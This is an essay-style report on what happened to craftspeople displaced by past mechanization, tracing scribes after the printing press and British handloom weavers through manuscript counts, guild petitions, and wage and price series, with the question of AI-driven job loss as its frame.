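# What happened to craftspeople displaced by past mechanization, and what it tells us about AI

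## The machines, the trades and how a worker's loss is measured

Mechanization transfers a task from human hands to a machine. In Europe and North America it has removed the main task of one trade after another since the fifteenth century, when the printing press took over the copying of books. Spinning, weaving, threshing, shoemaking, typesetting and the switching of telephone calls followed. Economists have mostly judged the results by totals such as output, average wages and the number of jobs, and those totals look good over the past two centuries. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) notes that new jobs have outnumbered lost ones over that period, but that some workers went without work or saw their skills lose value. It adds that the damage may have lasted in particular places and families.

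Economy-wide totals don't show what happened to displaced craftspeople. An economy can add jobs every year while a compositor who lost his job at 45 never again earns his old wage. The question has returned with artificial intelligence, which Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) warn in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* may raise average productivity and still replace many workers. Historians can say something about the workers as well as the trade in about ten past episodes.

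| Trade | Machine | Main period | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribes | Printing press | From about 1450 | Clerics, clerks and paid copyists in Europe |
| Handloom weavers | Power loom | 1810s to 1840s | About 240,000 people in Britain at the peak |
| Hand spinners | Spinning jenny, water-frame, mule | 1770s to early 1800s | Mostly women and children in Britain, at home |
| Threshers | Threshing machine | About 1800 to the 1830s | English farm labourers, in winter |
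| Typesetters | Linotype | From about 1890 | Skilled printers in the United States |
| Bottle blowers | Automatic bottle machine | From about 1905 | Skilled glassworkers in the United States |
| Cigar makers | Cigar-making machine | From about 1920 | Hand rollers in the United States |
| Shoemakers | Sewing and riveting machines | From the 1850s | Craftsmen in small shops and at home |
| Telephone operators | Automatic exchange | 1920s to 1970s | Mostly young women in the United States |
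| Various shrinking occupations | Computers and automated equipment | Since the 1980s | Office and factory workers |

The 1820 figure for weavers is an estimate, and figures for the early 1830s range from 200,000 to 250,000, depending on the source. Even 200,000 is well above the roughly 120,000 people who worked in Britain's cotton factories around 1820, by Acemoglu and Johnson's count.

### Losing a job and a trade shrinking

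Displacement means losing a job, or most of its pay, because a machine now does the task. The definition includes lost pay because workers often stay in a trade after its pay falls. Between 1813 and 1820 the number of British handloom weavers rose from about 212,000 to 240,000, while their earnings collapsed.

Occupational decline is a fall in the number of people in a trade. It can happen without displacing any incumbents, the people already working in the trade when the machine arrives. If employers stop hiring entrants, the young people who would have joined the trade without the machine, the trade shrinks as incumbents retire.

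Suppose a trade has 1,000 workers who all start at 20 and retire at 60, with equal numbers at every age. Each year 25 retire and 25 join. If employers cut hiring to 12 or 13 a year, then after forty years every original worker has retired at the normal age, about 500 younger people fill the remaining places, and nobody has lost a job. The loss falls on the 500 others who would have joined the trade and had to find other work.

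If the same trade halves in five years, only 125 people reach retirement in that time. Even if employers hire no one, 875 incumbents are left for 500 places, so 375 of them, more than four in ten of those still of working age, must leave. Without hiring, retirement alone would take twenty years to halve the trade. Real trades can shrink somewhat faster without dismissals, because people also quit and die before retirement, but the speed of the decline still matters a great deal to incumbents. A census would count 1,000 workers before and 500 after in both cases.

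### What economists mean by technological unemployment

The American economist Sumner Slichter wrote of "technological unemployment" in 1928, two years before John Maynard Keynes, who is often credited with the phrase, used it for what he called "a temporary phase of maladjustment". Economists have used it loosely ever since. In *What is Technological Unemployment?*, Küsters and Schneider (2025) found 133 relevant articles containing the term in twelve leading economics journals, and 85 of them did not define it. Only 38 dealt with how long such unemployment lasts. Of those, 30 treated it as purely temporary, three as purely permanent, and five as possibly either. Sixty-seven of the 133 articles gave no indication of scale, and the rest discussed it at the level of the whole economy, a sector or occupation, or the individual.

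Because "technological unemployment" is loosely defined, the same finding can be used to confirm or refute it. Suppose 1,000 compositors lose their jobs to a machine and find other work nine months later, while the national unemployment rate does not move. A writer thinking of the occupation will call this technological unemployment, while a writer thinking of the national rate will call it evidence that technological unemployment does not occur. Küsters and Schneider show that some of the most cited work is divided in this way. They also found that 97 of 133 articles by economists treat technological unemployment as possible in theory and only four as impossible, but this apparent agreement is weakened because the articles may not mean the same thing by the term.

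As a remedy, they propose a general definition, roughly job loss that new technology causes and that no new job immediately follows, with labels for scale and duration. This report similarly defines technological unemployment as lack of work caused by labour-saving technology, and states the duration and scale each time. This still covers only part of displacement. By the usual international standard, an unemployed person must be looking for work, so an old craftsman who gives up looking drops out of the figures, and a weaver who keeps working for a fraction of his former pay never enters them.

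### How a machine can raise output and lower wages

Economists now tend to treat a job as a bundle of tasks, a fairly recent approach. Schneider and Vipond describe three successive models in an earlier version of their paper. The first dealt mainly with the extra pay that new technology brings to educated workers and left out job loss. The second, from the early 2000s, followed the separate tasks within an occupation, on the view that machines replace routine tasks most easily. In the most recent, machines take over some tasks and people take up others, so the model covers both lost and new jobs.

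Automation in this account is the substitution of machinery for tasks that people used to do. Taken alone, it reduces the need for labour. Three things can work the other way:

- **Cheaper output.** If buyers respond strongly to a lower price, the trade may need more people for the tasks the machine cannot do.
- **Hiring elsewhere.** Cheap yarn from spinning machines created a boom in handloom weaving at the end of the eighteenth century, and households that spend less on one thing can spend more on another.
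- **New tasks.** These are kinds of work that did not exist before and in which people outperform machines. Acemoglu and Johnson consider them the most powerful of the three, but date their wide spread in Britain only to about 1850, long after the power loom.

Absorption is the movement of displaced workers into jobs with other employers, in other trades or in other places. How much of it comes from cheaper output depends on how far the machine cuts the labour in each unit, how far that cuts the cost, how far the lower cost reduces the price, and how much buyers respond. The economist Hans Staehle set out this chain in 1940, and Küsters and Schneider quote it. If a machine halves the labour in a yard of cloth, sales have to double to keep employment in the trade level. If any link is weak, for example because a manufacturer keeps the savings as profit, there are fewer jobs.

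Average pay can fall even when output per worker rises. Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the share of output that goes to workers, and automation tends to reduce that share. If each worker produces goods worth £100 a year and workers receive 70 per cent, average pay is £70. If a machine then raises output per worker to £150 but cuts the workers' share to 40 per cent, average pay falls to £60.

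The share can fall because an employer sets pay by how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Average output per worker includes everything the machine makes, but the marginal product may be small, since the machine already does the main task and an extra worker can only fetch things and mind the machine. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that in the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for production, the average and marginal products always move in proportion, so an economist who starts from it has assumed that pay follows productivity. They also stress bargaining. British weavers of the 1810s had no legal right to negotiate together, and fewer than one man in ten could vote, so employers did not have to share gains with them even when they could have.

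### Ricardo changes his mind

The belief that displaced labour always finds new work predates all of these models. Its best-known early advocate, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, argued in 1803 that machines cause temporary hardship and lasting gain. He reasoned that building and maintaining machines creates jobs, that cheaper goods create demand, and that machines spread slowly enough for a government to offer work on roads and canals.

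David Ricardo, an English contemporary of Say's and one of the founders of modern economics, at first held much the same view. He gave the example of a machine that lets the same workers make four times as many stockings when people want only twice as many. Some stocking makers lose their jobs. But Ricardo reasoned that the owner of the capital that had paid them would still want to use it and, because human wants have no limit, would hire the same amount of labour to make something else.

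Ricardo was late to abandon this view. In 1817 he rejected a contrary argument from John Barton, who wrote on the condition of the poor. On 16 December 1819 (Hansard's date), he told the Commons in a debate on the reformer Robert Owen's plan for the poor that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". The *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* (Sraffa, 1951) traces the rest from letters. In 1820 Ricardo talked a fellow economist, J. R. McCulloch, out of the opposite opinion, and at the end of November he had apparently still not changed his mind. By 12 March 1821 Malthus was telling a correspondent that Ricardo had, and in a notice dated 26 March Ricardo announced a new chapter on machinery for the third edition of his main work. That same month McCulloch declared in print that no improvement in machinery could possibly reduce the demand for labour, and he was furious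 when he saw Ricardo's chapter.

Historians disagree slightly about whether the 1817 edition contained the view Ricardo later retracted. Küsters and Schneider quote passages from it in praise of machinery, whereas Sraffa holds that Ricardo had not stated his earlier view there. Both can be right, because the 1817 passages concern cheap and abundant goods, and the specific claim about the demand for labour comes from the speech and the letters.

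In the new chapter of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. His workers normally produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which covers the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half the workers to build a machine.

| | Normal year | Year of building | Year after |
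|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine built | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is as rich as before and has no reason to hesitate. Yet his fund for wages has dropped by more than half, because £7,500 of it has gone into a machine and can no longer support workers. Ricardo explained that he had wrongly assumed that whenever a country's net income (its profits and rents) grows, the gross income that supports its workers must grow too. He concluded that the workers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error".

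It is uncertain why Ricardo changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think events moved him, especially the weavers' protests and his seat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, though they concede that nobody has found a decisive moment. A friend wrote in his diary that Ricardo attributed the change to an objection raised over dinner. The surviving letters and notes show how his theory changed, but the evidence that the weavers influenced him is circumstantial.

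Ricardo also offered reassurance in the chapter. He had supposed a sudden invention for the sake of clarity, but wrote that in practice machines arrive gradually and are mostly funded by new savings. Higher profits would "soon" create a fund larger than the one lost, and a country that refused machines would only drive its capital abroad. Senior argued in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that machines endanger workers only when workers build them instead of making goods for workers, or when the machines themselves consume such goods, as horses eat grain. According to Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, Malthus and McCulloch read Ricardo's chapter as support for working-class opposition to machinery, while John Stuart Mill and, later, John Hicks found the answer to that opposition in it.

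Ricardo offered no evidence for the word "soon", and the timing matters a great deal. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, wrote that by many estimates British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains of the Industrial Revolution. Absorption that slow comes too late for workers already in the trade, and the new jobs may go to other people. Joseph Schumpeter thought technological unemployment was temporary for the individual, but he acknowledged in 1939 that many workmen never got their old kind of employment back, and that a new job could come after long hardship and require less skill.

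### What a worker can lose

Pay is the easiest loss to trace, but it is still easy to misread. Many craftspeople earned a piece rate, or pay per unit produced, so their weekly earnings depended on output as well as on the rate. A weaver whose rate falls from six pence a piece to four might lengthen her week from 60 hours to 75 and make 50 pieces instead of 40. Her rate has fallen by a third, but her weekly earnings have dropped only 17 per cent, from 240 pence to 200. If prices rise by a tenth over the same period, her real weekly wage, which is pay divided by the price of a typical basket of goods, is down 24 per cent, and her real hourly wage is down 39 per cent. A historian could quote any of these figures, and they would support quite different accounts of her loss.

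The outcomes should therefore include hours and also autonomy, which is control over when and how one works. Weavers at home set their own pace, unlike factory hands. Machines often also bring deskilling, a change in production that lets less trained workers do what trained craftspeople did, but they need not. Among the cotton machines of the 1770s and 1780s, the jenny multiplied what a spinner's hands could do, whereas the historian Sydney Chapman called the water-frame "a substitute for human skill".

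A worker's loss also depends on how long it took to find another job, what that job paid and whether it used anything the worker knew, or on whether the worker stopped working altogether. Property shows what a family had to sell or never managed to buy. The last outcome is the children's prospects. Craftspeople's sons and daughters were often the people who would have entered the trade but never did, and it takes decades to learn whether they ended up better or worse placed than their parents. Schneider and Vipond argue that only long-run history can answer that question, since the effects of recent inventions are still unfolding. Linked censuses are valuable here because they match records of the same person across successive censuses, showing changes of job, place and property.

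### Compared with what

A fall in pay after a machine arrives does not prove that the machine caused the fall. The weavers' pay fell in the years around 1815, when the wars with France ended, and Ricardo argued in his chapter on machinery that peace would push wages down by returning soldiers and sailors to the labour market. Isolating the machine's effect requires a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened to the same workers without it.

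Nobody can observe how displaced workers would have fared without the machine, so researchers compare them with similar workers who faced no such machine. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people working in a trade when a machine arrives have left it ten years later. If 45 of every 100 left a similar trade without such a machine over the same years, the machine accounts for about 15 of the departures, and the other 45 would have happened anyway. Researchers often compare degrees of exposure, which is how strongly a worker, place or occupation faces competition from a machine, as a given study measures it. They ask whether the more exposed fared worse than the less exposed.

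Every study of this kind has the same weakness, because the comparison group lives in the same economy as the displaced workers. If displaced workers crowd into other trades and lower the pay there, the comparison group loses too, and the measured gap understates the harm. The gap also leaves out the gain from cheap cloth, which benefits both groups. Comparison groups are harder to find for earlier episodes. Historians studying the scribes of the fifteenth century have no censuses to link and few careers to follow, so they have to begin with the books themselves.

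## Scribes after the printing press: evidence from book counts and trade records

Accounts of early printing often describe scribes ruined by the press. In *Notizie sulla tipografia ligure sino a tutto il secolo XVI*, Giuliani wrote in the nineteenth century that printing threatened a very large number of copyists with hunger, and that 6,000 of them had delayed its arrival in Paris until 1470, but he gave no source for that figure. Surviving books show clearly enough that the press took over most copying, but it is much harder to establish how many people had lived by copying and what they did afterwards.

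### Who copied books

Monks and nuns copied books for their own religious houses without wages. Copying around the universities had been commercial since the thirteenth century, and stationers in Paris hired copyists to fill orders. Alexander Lee's *The war against printing*, in Engelsberg Ideas, describes the pecia system used in Paris, Oxford and Bologna, where students rented a book one section at a time so that several could copy it at once. Scribes in towns such as Bruges and London worked in the same neighbourhoods as other book craftsmen. According to Smarthistory, they hung sheets outside their doors to show customers which scripts they could write.

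Much copying happened outside these trades. In 1472 Genoa's guild of book scribes told the city's rulers that countless poor citizens copied books in secret to get by. Other people copied for themselves. The historian Paul Needham, whose account appears in History of Information's *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased*, gives the example of a Latin-German dictionary, the *Vocabularius Ex quo*, which survives in about 250 fifteenth-century manuscripts. Many end with a note in which the writer calls himself a student in Ulm, Basel or some other town. A student who could buy the dictionary in print no longer had to copy it. Only people who copied for money could be displaced, and nobody knows what share of the books they wrote.

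### What the press made cheaper

A buyer paid a scribe as much for the tenth copy of a book as for the first. Between 1458 and 1460 the scribe Wolricus Hornen earned 115 pounds heller for writing 113 quires (gathered sheets) and part of a psalter for the library of a German cleric named Mitte. He earned another 29 pounds for illuminating and 116 for binding three volumes. The press of the 1460s could replace only the copying, which accounted for 44 per cent of these payments. Mitte bought his first printed books in 1468 and 1469.

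Most of the labour in printing comes at the start, when a typesetter sets each page once for the press to repeat. Typesetting was itself a new craft that printing created. Suppose that setting and correcting a page takes as much labour as copying it by hand twenty times. A run of twenty copies would then save no labour. According to figures in Research Fragments' *Graphing Neddermeyer* (2013), Sweynheym and Pannartz, who printed at Subiaco and Rome, usually made 275 copies. At that run size, setting the type would take about a fourteenth of a scribe's labour per copy, plus some time at the press. Printers could therefore undercut scribes on grammars and prayer books, which thousands of people wanted, but not for someone who needed a single copy of a contract or family chronicle.

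Contemporaries gave very high estimates of the labor printing saved. Lee quotes the humanist Benedetto Brugnoli, who said that twenty men could now print more books in a month than a hundred had previously copied in a year. Taken literally, this means a printer was more than sixty times as productive as a scribe, but Brugnoli was praising the invention and had no reason to be exact.

### Counting the manuscripts

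Most medieval manuscripts carry no date, so historians count the ones that do. Needham used about 10,400 dated manuscripts from the fifteenth century.

| Years | Surviving dated manuscripts |
|---|---|
| 1436–40 | 583 |
| 1446–50 | 688 |
| 1451–55 | 822 |
| 1456–60 | 949 |
| 1461–65 | 1,001 |
| 1466–70 | 1,035 |
| 1471–75 | 800 |
| 1476–80 | 531 |
| 1481–85 | 389 |
| 1486–90 | 309 |

Manuscript copying grew for more than fifteen years alongside the first presses. Only 325 to 350 surviving printed editions date from before 1470, but more than 400 date from 1470 and 1471, and nearly 800 from 1472 and 1473. In those same years, the number of manuscripts began to fall. It almost halved in a decade and fell by 70 per cent in two decades. Needham considers this unusually strong evidence of cause and effect.

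Retirement alone shrinks a trade by about a quarter in ten years. If full-time professionals had produced all the handwritten books, retirement could have accounted for only about half of the fall in output in the 1470s, and many mid-career scribes must have lost work. But students and monks wrote an unknown share, so professionals' work could have fallen by less than the total, or by more if paying customers switched to print first.

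Dated books may also be a poor sample. In *Medienwechsel*, an essay on Augsburg's change from manuscript to print, Hägele notes that most scribes left out their names and recorded the date and place only irregularly. If paid copyists dated their work less often than students did, the series mainly tracks people who had little to lose from printing.

The most ambitious attempt to turn such counts into totals is Uwe Neddermeyer's two-volume *Von der Handschrift zum gedruckten Buch* (1998). He published first results in 1997 as "Why were there no riots of the scribes?" He collected data on 25,000 dated manuscripts held in 1,367 libraries, and 18,000 of the manuscripts came from the Holy Roman Empire. To estimate total output from these, one has to allow for undated and lost books. If one manuscript in ten carried a date and one in fifteen survived, for instance, each dated survivor would stand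 for 150 books. An error in either rate would change the total a great deal, but not the date of the peak, provided the rates stayed roughly the same over the century.

The least certain figure for printed books is the number of copies in each edition. Neddermeyer gathered the known print runs, but Research Fragments shows that of the 86 editions before 1480 with known runs, 36 came from a single firm, Sweynheym and Pannartz. The editions in his sample whose surviving copies he could count average 40 copies each, against 14.4 for all fifteenth-century printed books, so the sample leans towards editions that survived well. Other scholars criticised both his data and his methods. The conclusion that print far outproduced hand copying does not depend on these details, however. Princeton University Library's *Epilogue* puts the surviving editions printed from 1470 to 1500 at about 28,000, which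 makes seven million books at 250 copies each and fourteen million at 500. Researchers have to do this multiplication to compare printed books with manuscripts, because the best-known long-run series, by the historians Buringh and van Zanden, counts individual manuscripts but only editions of printed books, as Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* explains.

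Neddermeyer traces the growth in written culture back to the twelfth and thirteenth centuries and credits much of it to townspeople who began to own small private libraries. The trade had therefore been growing for generations when the press arrived, which is part of an answer to his question about riots. Even in the late 1470s, the number of dated manuscripts was only slightly below that of the late 1430s. Older scribes had worked in a market that small before, but those who trained during the boom of the 1460s had not, and they had the most working years left.

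### Complaints

Genoa's scribes came closest to an organised protest. In May 1472 their guild petitioned the vice-governor and council against foreigners who had begun printing books in the city. The scribes said that the printers were destroying their craft, paid no public taxes and would leave once they had made money, as they had done elsewhere. They asked the council to reserve a short list of titles for them, mainly breviaries, missals, psalters, Latin grammars and a few school authors. They also asked to be allowed to seize forbidden copies and have the printers arrested. They said that without help they would have to give up the craft or leave the city. Giuliani published the Latin text of the petition.

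They depended on the books on their list, which they called few and of little value. These were cheap standard texts that schools and churches kept ordering, the kind best suited to long print runs. In the same petition they asked for a ban on copying these books onto poor sheepskin, on which the writing barely lasted two years. They blamed priests and some of their own members for the practice, so scribes at the bottom of the market were already competing hard with one another and with amateurs.

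Staglieno, in *Sui primordi dell'arte della stampa in Genova*, read the guild's petition as a proposed compromise, since it left every other title to the press. The council passed it to the officials who reviewed guild statutes, and their decision is unknown. Contracts in Staglieno's study show that two printers from the Low Countries had been at work in Genoa since 1471 with money from three prominent lawyers. Plague and quarrels broke up their business, though a legend grew up that the guild had driven printers out of the city. One of the two went to prison at a partner's demand, and by October 1474 the press and type had been sold for seven ducats.

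Two clerics left the best-known protests, and neither depended on wages from copying. Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar near Venice, asked the doge in 1473 or 1474 to ban printing. Lee reports that he accused the printers of coming to Italy to put scribes out of work, but most of his anger was about faulty texts and immoral books.

Johannes Trithemius, abbot of the German Benedictine house of Sponheim, finished *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492, after two decades of falling manuscript output. Benecchi's *Edition traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème* finds that, despite its title, the book praises the practice of copying more than the copyists. Trithemius was writing about monks, for whom copying was a discipline. Brann's *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing* adds that he did not oppose the press in principle and saw it, on balance, as a divinely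 inspired aid. He had his own book printed at Mainz in 1494. Another Benedictine, Abbot Melchior of St Ulrich and Afra in Augsburg, had bought a press in 1472, partly in the hope of keeping his monks from idleness. Trithemius's book is good evidence of what an abbot feared for his monastery, but it offers almost none about what copyists in towns earned.

### Where copyists went

Some scribes went into printing. The clearest examples are from Augsburg, where Hägele writes that new printers had often worked in the manuscript trade as scribes, illuminators, woodcutters or booksellers. A 1463 record calls Johann Schüssler a scribe. He supplied a long handwritten work to a monastery that year and was printing by 1470. Johann Bämler, a scribe and illuminator, produced nearly 150 editions by 1495.

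Historians have exaggerated how often scribes became printers. In 1928 Friedrich Bauer, who wrote a chronicle of type foundries, described the first Augsburg printers as generally having been scribes. The historian who translated his chapter for TypeOff (2023) doubts that so many were. The city's tax rolls list Günther Zainer, Augsburg's first printer, as a scribe until 1474, although he had been printing there since 1468. A scholar suggested in 1924 that the clerks had no separate word for a printer. Counting scribes who became printers from those rolls will therefore give too high a number. Printing was also a risky trade to enter. Lee reports that of roughly 100 printing houses that worked in Venice up to 1490, only 23 were active in the following decade. The Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges became a printer, then went back to copying when his press failed.

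Type design offered scribes very little work. Vinzenz Rockner, who designed the type for the *Theuerdank*, an illustrated book of 1517, already had a post as an imperial secretary.

Decoration employed more people for a while, because cheaper books raised demand for a task that the press could not yet do. Early printers left spaces for initials and headings, which a rubricator added by hand in colour. Bämler sold books in various stages of completion, and his workshop painted many of them. In Genoa the bookseller Bartolomeo Lupoto, who had dealt only in manuscripts, began to offer decorated printed books, according to History of Information's *Scribes in Genoa Attempt to Block Competition from Printers*. The demand did not last, and in his German Bible of 1475, only seven years after Augsburg's first printed book, Zainer printed the decorated initials and red headings, which left the rubricator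 almost nothing to do.

Some scribes kept copying. Rich collectors such as Federico da Montefeltro preferred manuscripts, and Lee notes that commissions continued for decades. Printed and handwritten books also influenced each other, and *Between Manuscript and Print* (Brockstieger and Schweitzer-Martin, 2023) emphasises this relationship over a simple replacement of one by the other. The Augsburg scribe Konrad Bollstatter, for example, owned a chronicle from Bämler's press.

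The largest possible source of other work for scribes was writing other than books. Merchants, courts and town governments were producing more letters, accounts and records, and Hägele lists this among the reasons demand for texts had risen before Gutenberg. Each document was different, so the press could not replace scribes in this work. Scribes could also teach. In 1470 a priest asked the government of Lucca for a subsidy to set up a press, and the government offered him two florins a month on condition that he also teach writing in public. An author claimed in 1498 that everyone now wanted to read and write.

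But the spread of literacy also let more people compete for clerks' jobs or do without a clerk. In England people were learning to write in grammar schools, writing schools, universities and private homes. A notary needed legal training as well as good handwriting. There was real demand for clerks and notaries, but the sources do not show whether dismissed book copyists took these jobs, so claims that many did are plausible but undocumented.

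### How far the ruined class of scribes is real

The popular claim is right that scribes lost work. Paid copying of standard texts shrank within a generation, too fast for retirement alone to explain unless amateurs accounted for much of the fall. What the claim says about the scribes themselves is unproven, because no series of their wages spans the change and Hornen's 115 pounds is a single price from before the fall. To measure their loss, a historian would need the rate per quire in one town from about 1460 to 1490 and a rough estimate of how many quires a scribe could still sell.

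Scribes could have lost a large part of their income without rioting, so the lack of riots is weak evidence that printing did them little harm. Monks had no wages to defend, people who copied in secret could hardly march together, and guilds could object by legal means, as Genoa's did.

The few careers on record also make the change look easier than it probably was. Printers left records because they put their names in their books, and successful ones paid taxes and bought property. Vespasiano da Bisticci, the leading manuscript dealer in Florence, retired in 1480, supposedly because printing had disappointed him, but he too was a businessman, with a shop and wealthy customers. A copyist of school grammars who gave up in 1475 and found worse-paid work would not appear in any of these sources. Scribes who could also decorate, bind or sell books, as Hornen and Bämler could, probably had the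 best chances. The poor citizens who copied schoolbooks in Genoa had fewer alternatives, and they are known only from their guild's petition.

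## Handloom weavers: evidence from wage and price series

The statistician George Henry Wood published a wage series for Britain's handloom cotton weavers in 1910. It begins in 1806, when almost all British cotton weaving was still done by hand, and shows average weekly earnings falling by almost three-fifths over the next fourteen years. Acemoglu and Johnson, who use the series, call the collapse incontrovertible, and the other wage evidence is consistent with this. The cause is harder to establish, because most of the fall came when there were still few power looms.

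### Weaving at home for a manufacturer

Most cotton weavers worked under what historians call the putting-out system. A manufacturer bought the yarn, wound the lengthwise threads (the warp) onto a beam that fitted the loom, and supplied the crosswise thread (the weft). The weaver made the cloth at home, and the manufacturer collected it and paid a piece rate. The economic historian Robert Allen used this arrangement to reconstruct weavers' pay from the price of cloth:

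weekly pay = (price of a piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

Handloom weavers' pay could swing much more than the price of their cloth. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) gives figures for a standard cloth used for printing, made in 29-yard pieces. A good weaver made about two pieces a week in 47.5 hours of actual work. Between 1800 and 1814 a piece sold for 279d on average (d is the old penny, 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound). The yarn cost about 189d, which left 90d for the manufacturer and the weaver together. If the price of cloth fell by 30d, or 11 per cent, while yarn cost the same, that 90d would shrink by a third.

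Handloom weaving first expanded, in the boom that cheap machine-spun yarn set off from the 1780s. According to a summary of *The labour force*, a chapter by the historian Duncan Bythell, cotton hand weavers did not exist as a distinct group before the 1770s, but numbered about 108,000 by 1788 and about 184,000 by 1806. William Radcliffe, a cotton manufacturer who wrote *Origin of the New System of Manufacture* (1828), remembered people knocking windows into barns and cart-houses to make room for looms. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* recounts that farmers had to raise wages to keep their labourers.

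Radcliffe, looking back 25 years or more on people he had employed, described the weavers of these years as owning watches, mahogany clocks and sometimes a cow. The economist Sydney Chapman, in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904), accepts this picture for weavers of fine cloth, such as the muslin weavers who wore top boots and ruffled shirts to take their work back to the manufacturer. He rejects it for weavers of fustian, a coarse and heavy cloth, whose condition an Oldham diarist already called wretched in 1793. Coarse weaving took little skill, and people who failed at finer work fell back on it.

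Historians date the "golden age" of the handloom weaver differently. Acemoglu and Johnson put it at about 1780 to 1800. Allen estimates that weavers earned no more than building labourers around 1770 and again around 1790, and earned much more only from the late 1790s, for about twenty years.

### Pay falls by three-fifths

| | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay | Cotton factory hands | Their weekly pay |
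|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | 90,000 | 121d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 126,000 | 124d |

In 1806 weavers earned twice as much as factory hands. By 1820 they earned a fifth less, and by 1830 they were down to 75d a week while factory pay stayed near 120d. The average for the whole industry weights each group by its size:

- 1806: (90,000 × 121d + 184,000 × 240d) ÷ 274,000 = about 200d
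- 1820: (126,000 × 124d + 240,000 × 99d) ÷ 366,000 = about 108d

Average pay in Britain's fastest-growing industry almost halved, although factory pay rose slightly. Nearly all of the fall came from lower pay for handloom weavers. Hardly any came from people leaving well-paid weaving for worse-paid factory work, because hand weavers made up about two-thirds of the workforce in both years.

Wood's figures are weekly earnings, and they understate the fall in hourly pay. Weavers responded to lower piece rates by working longer hours, which put even more cloth on the market. Witnesses in the 1830s reported working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. If weavers worked Allen's figure of 47.5 hours a week in 1806 and 84 hours in 1830, their hourly pay fell from about 5d to less than 1d. This is a fall of 82 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for weekly earnings. The two figures for hours come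 from different kinds of source, so the 82 per cent is only a rough guide.

Wood's series gives the average wage of whoever was weaving in a given year, so it does not track what happened to weavers who left. Chapman thought that the most alert weavers had left for other work while people hardly anyone else would hire took up weaving. If so, some of the fall in the average reflects a change in who the weavers were, and those who left may have done better than the series suggests.

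According to Wood's local figures, a family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833. Loom repairs, rent and similar costs fell only from 5s 3d to 4s 3d a week, so the amount left for food, clothing and everything else fell by 83 per cent, from 46s 9d to 7s 9d.

### What the money would buy

In 1835 a select committee of the House of Commons reported on the weavers' petitions. It calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat weekly earnings at Bolton, a centre of fine weaving, would buy. Chapman reprints the results for a mixed basket, and Schulze-Gaevernitz, in *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent*, gives the same wages in flour alone.

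| Years | Weekly earnings | Mixed basket | Wheat flour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 281 lb | 100 lb |
| 1804–11 | 20s 0d | 238 lb | 79 lb |
| 1811–18 | 14s 7d | 131 lb | 60 lb |
| 1818–25 | 8s 9d | 108 lb | 48 lb |
| 1825–32 | 6s 4d | 83 lb | 38 lb |

The basket assumes that a weaver spent a quarter of the wage on each food. In the first period the whole wage would have bought 100 lb of flour, 142 lb of oatmeal, 826 lb of potatoes or 55 lb of meat, so the basket weighs 281 lb, of which about 206 lb is potatoes. It therefore mostly follows the price of potatoes and exaggerates the loss for a family that lived on bread. Between the first period and 1825–32, money earnings fell by 76 per cent, the amount of the basket they would buy by 70 per cent, and the amount of flour by 62 per cent. Cheaper food offset part of the fall in earnings, but weavers' wages still fell by well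 over half on every measure.

Acemoglu and Johnson put handloom weavers' real pay in 1820 at about a quarter of its golden-age peak. That fraction depends on the peak chosen. They mention 40 shillings a week, which only some weavers earned, and starting from a figure that high makes it easier to find so large a fall. At Bolton, weavers earned 8s 9d a week in 1818–25, which was a third of their 1797–1804 earnings in money and almost half in the flour they could buy.

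A modern price index covers clothing, fuel and rent as well as food. Economic historians have argued for decades over the right index for this period, and the three in wide use are those of Charles Feinstein, Gregory Clark and Allen. Their estimates of money wages are close, but their estimates of prices after 1815 differ. The average British worker's real wages rose 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851 on Clark's index, 25 per cent on Allen's and 21 per cent on Feinstein's.

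Much of the dispute concerned how much weight to give bread. Feinstein assumed that bread and flour took up about 30 per cent of a working family's budget. Clark first assumed 18.5 per cent, partly because he averaged in a figure of 12.5 per cent from a 1734 political pamphlet. Allen checked both weights against Britain's wheat supply. Clark's implied that people ate less wheat than was available and Feinstein's that they ate more, so Allen settled on 28.5 per cent. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index, and Clark later raised his own weight for bread.

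Weavers' real pay fell whichever price index is used. Their money pay fell 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820, and no index shows prices falling nearly that much. On Allen's index, prices were about a tenth higher in the early 1820s than in the early 1800s, which puts the real loss at a little over 60 per cent. The choice of index matters more for factory hands, whose money pay rose 2 per cent but whose real pay fell about 10 per cent on Allen's index.

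### Whether to believe the petitioners

Much of the evidence on weavers' lives comes from inquiries the weavers had asked for. Select committees heard witnesses in 1834 and 1835, and a royal commission followed from 1837 to 1841. Bythell, whose 1969 book *The Handloom Weavers* is the standard study, warned that people petitioning for help had reason to exaggerate. Their supporters in Parliament also had reason to exaggerate. John Fielden, who wrote the bleakest description of the weavers, was pressing for a legal minimum wage. According to Hansard, John Maxwell, who moved the bill in 1835, told the Commons that a weaver's wage in 1797 had bought 281 pounds of flour. The 281 pounds was in fact the weight of the mixed basket, nearly three times the true figure for flour. The minister who opposed him, Charles Poulett Thomson, complained that the committee's questions had been longer than the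 answers.

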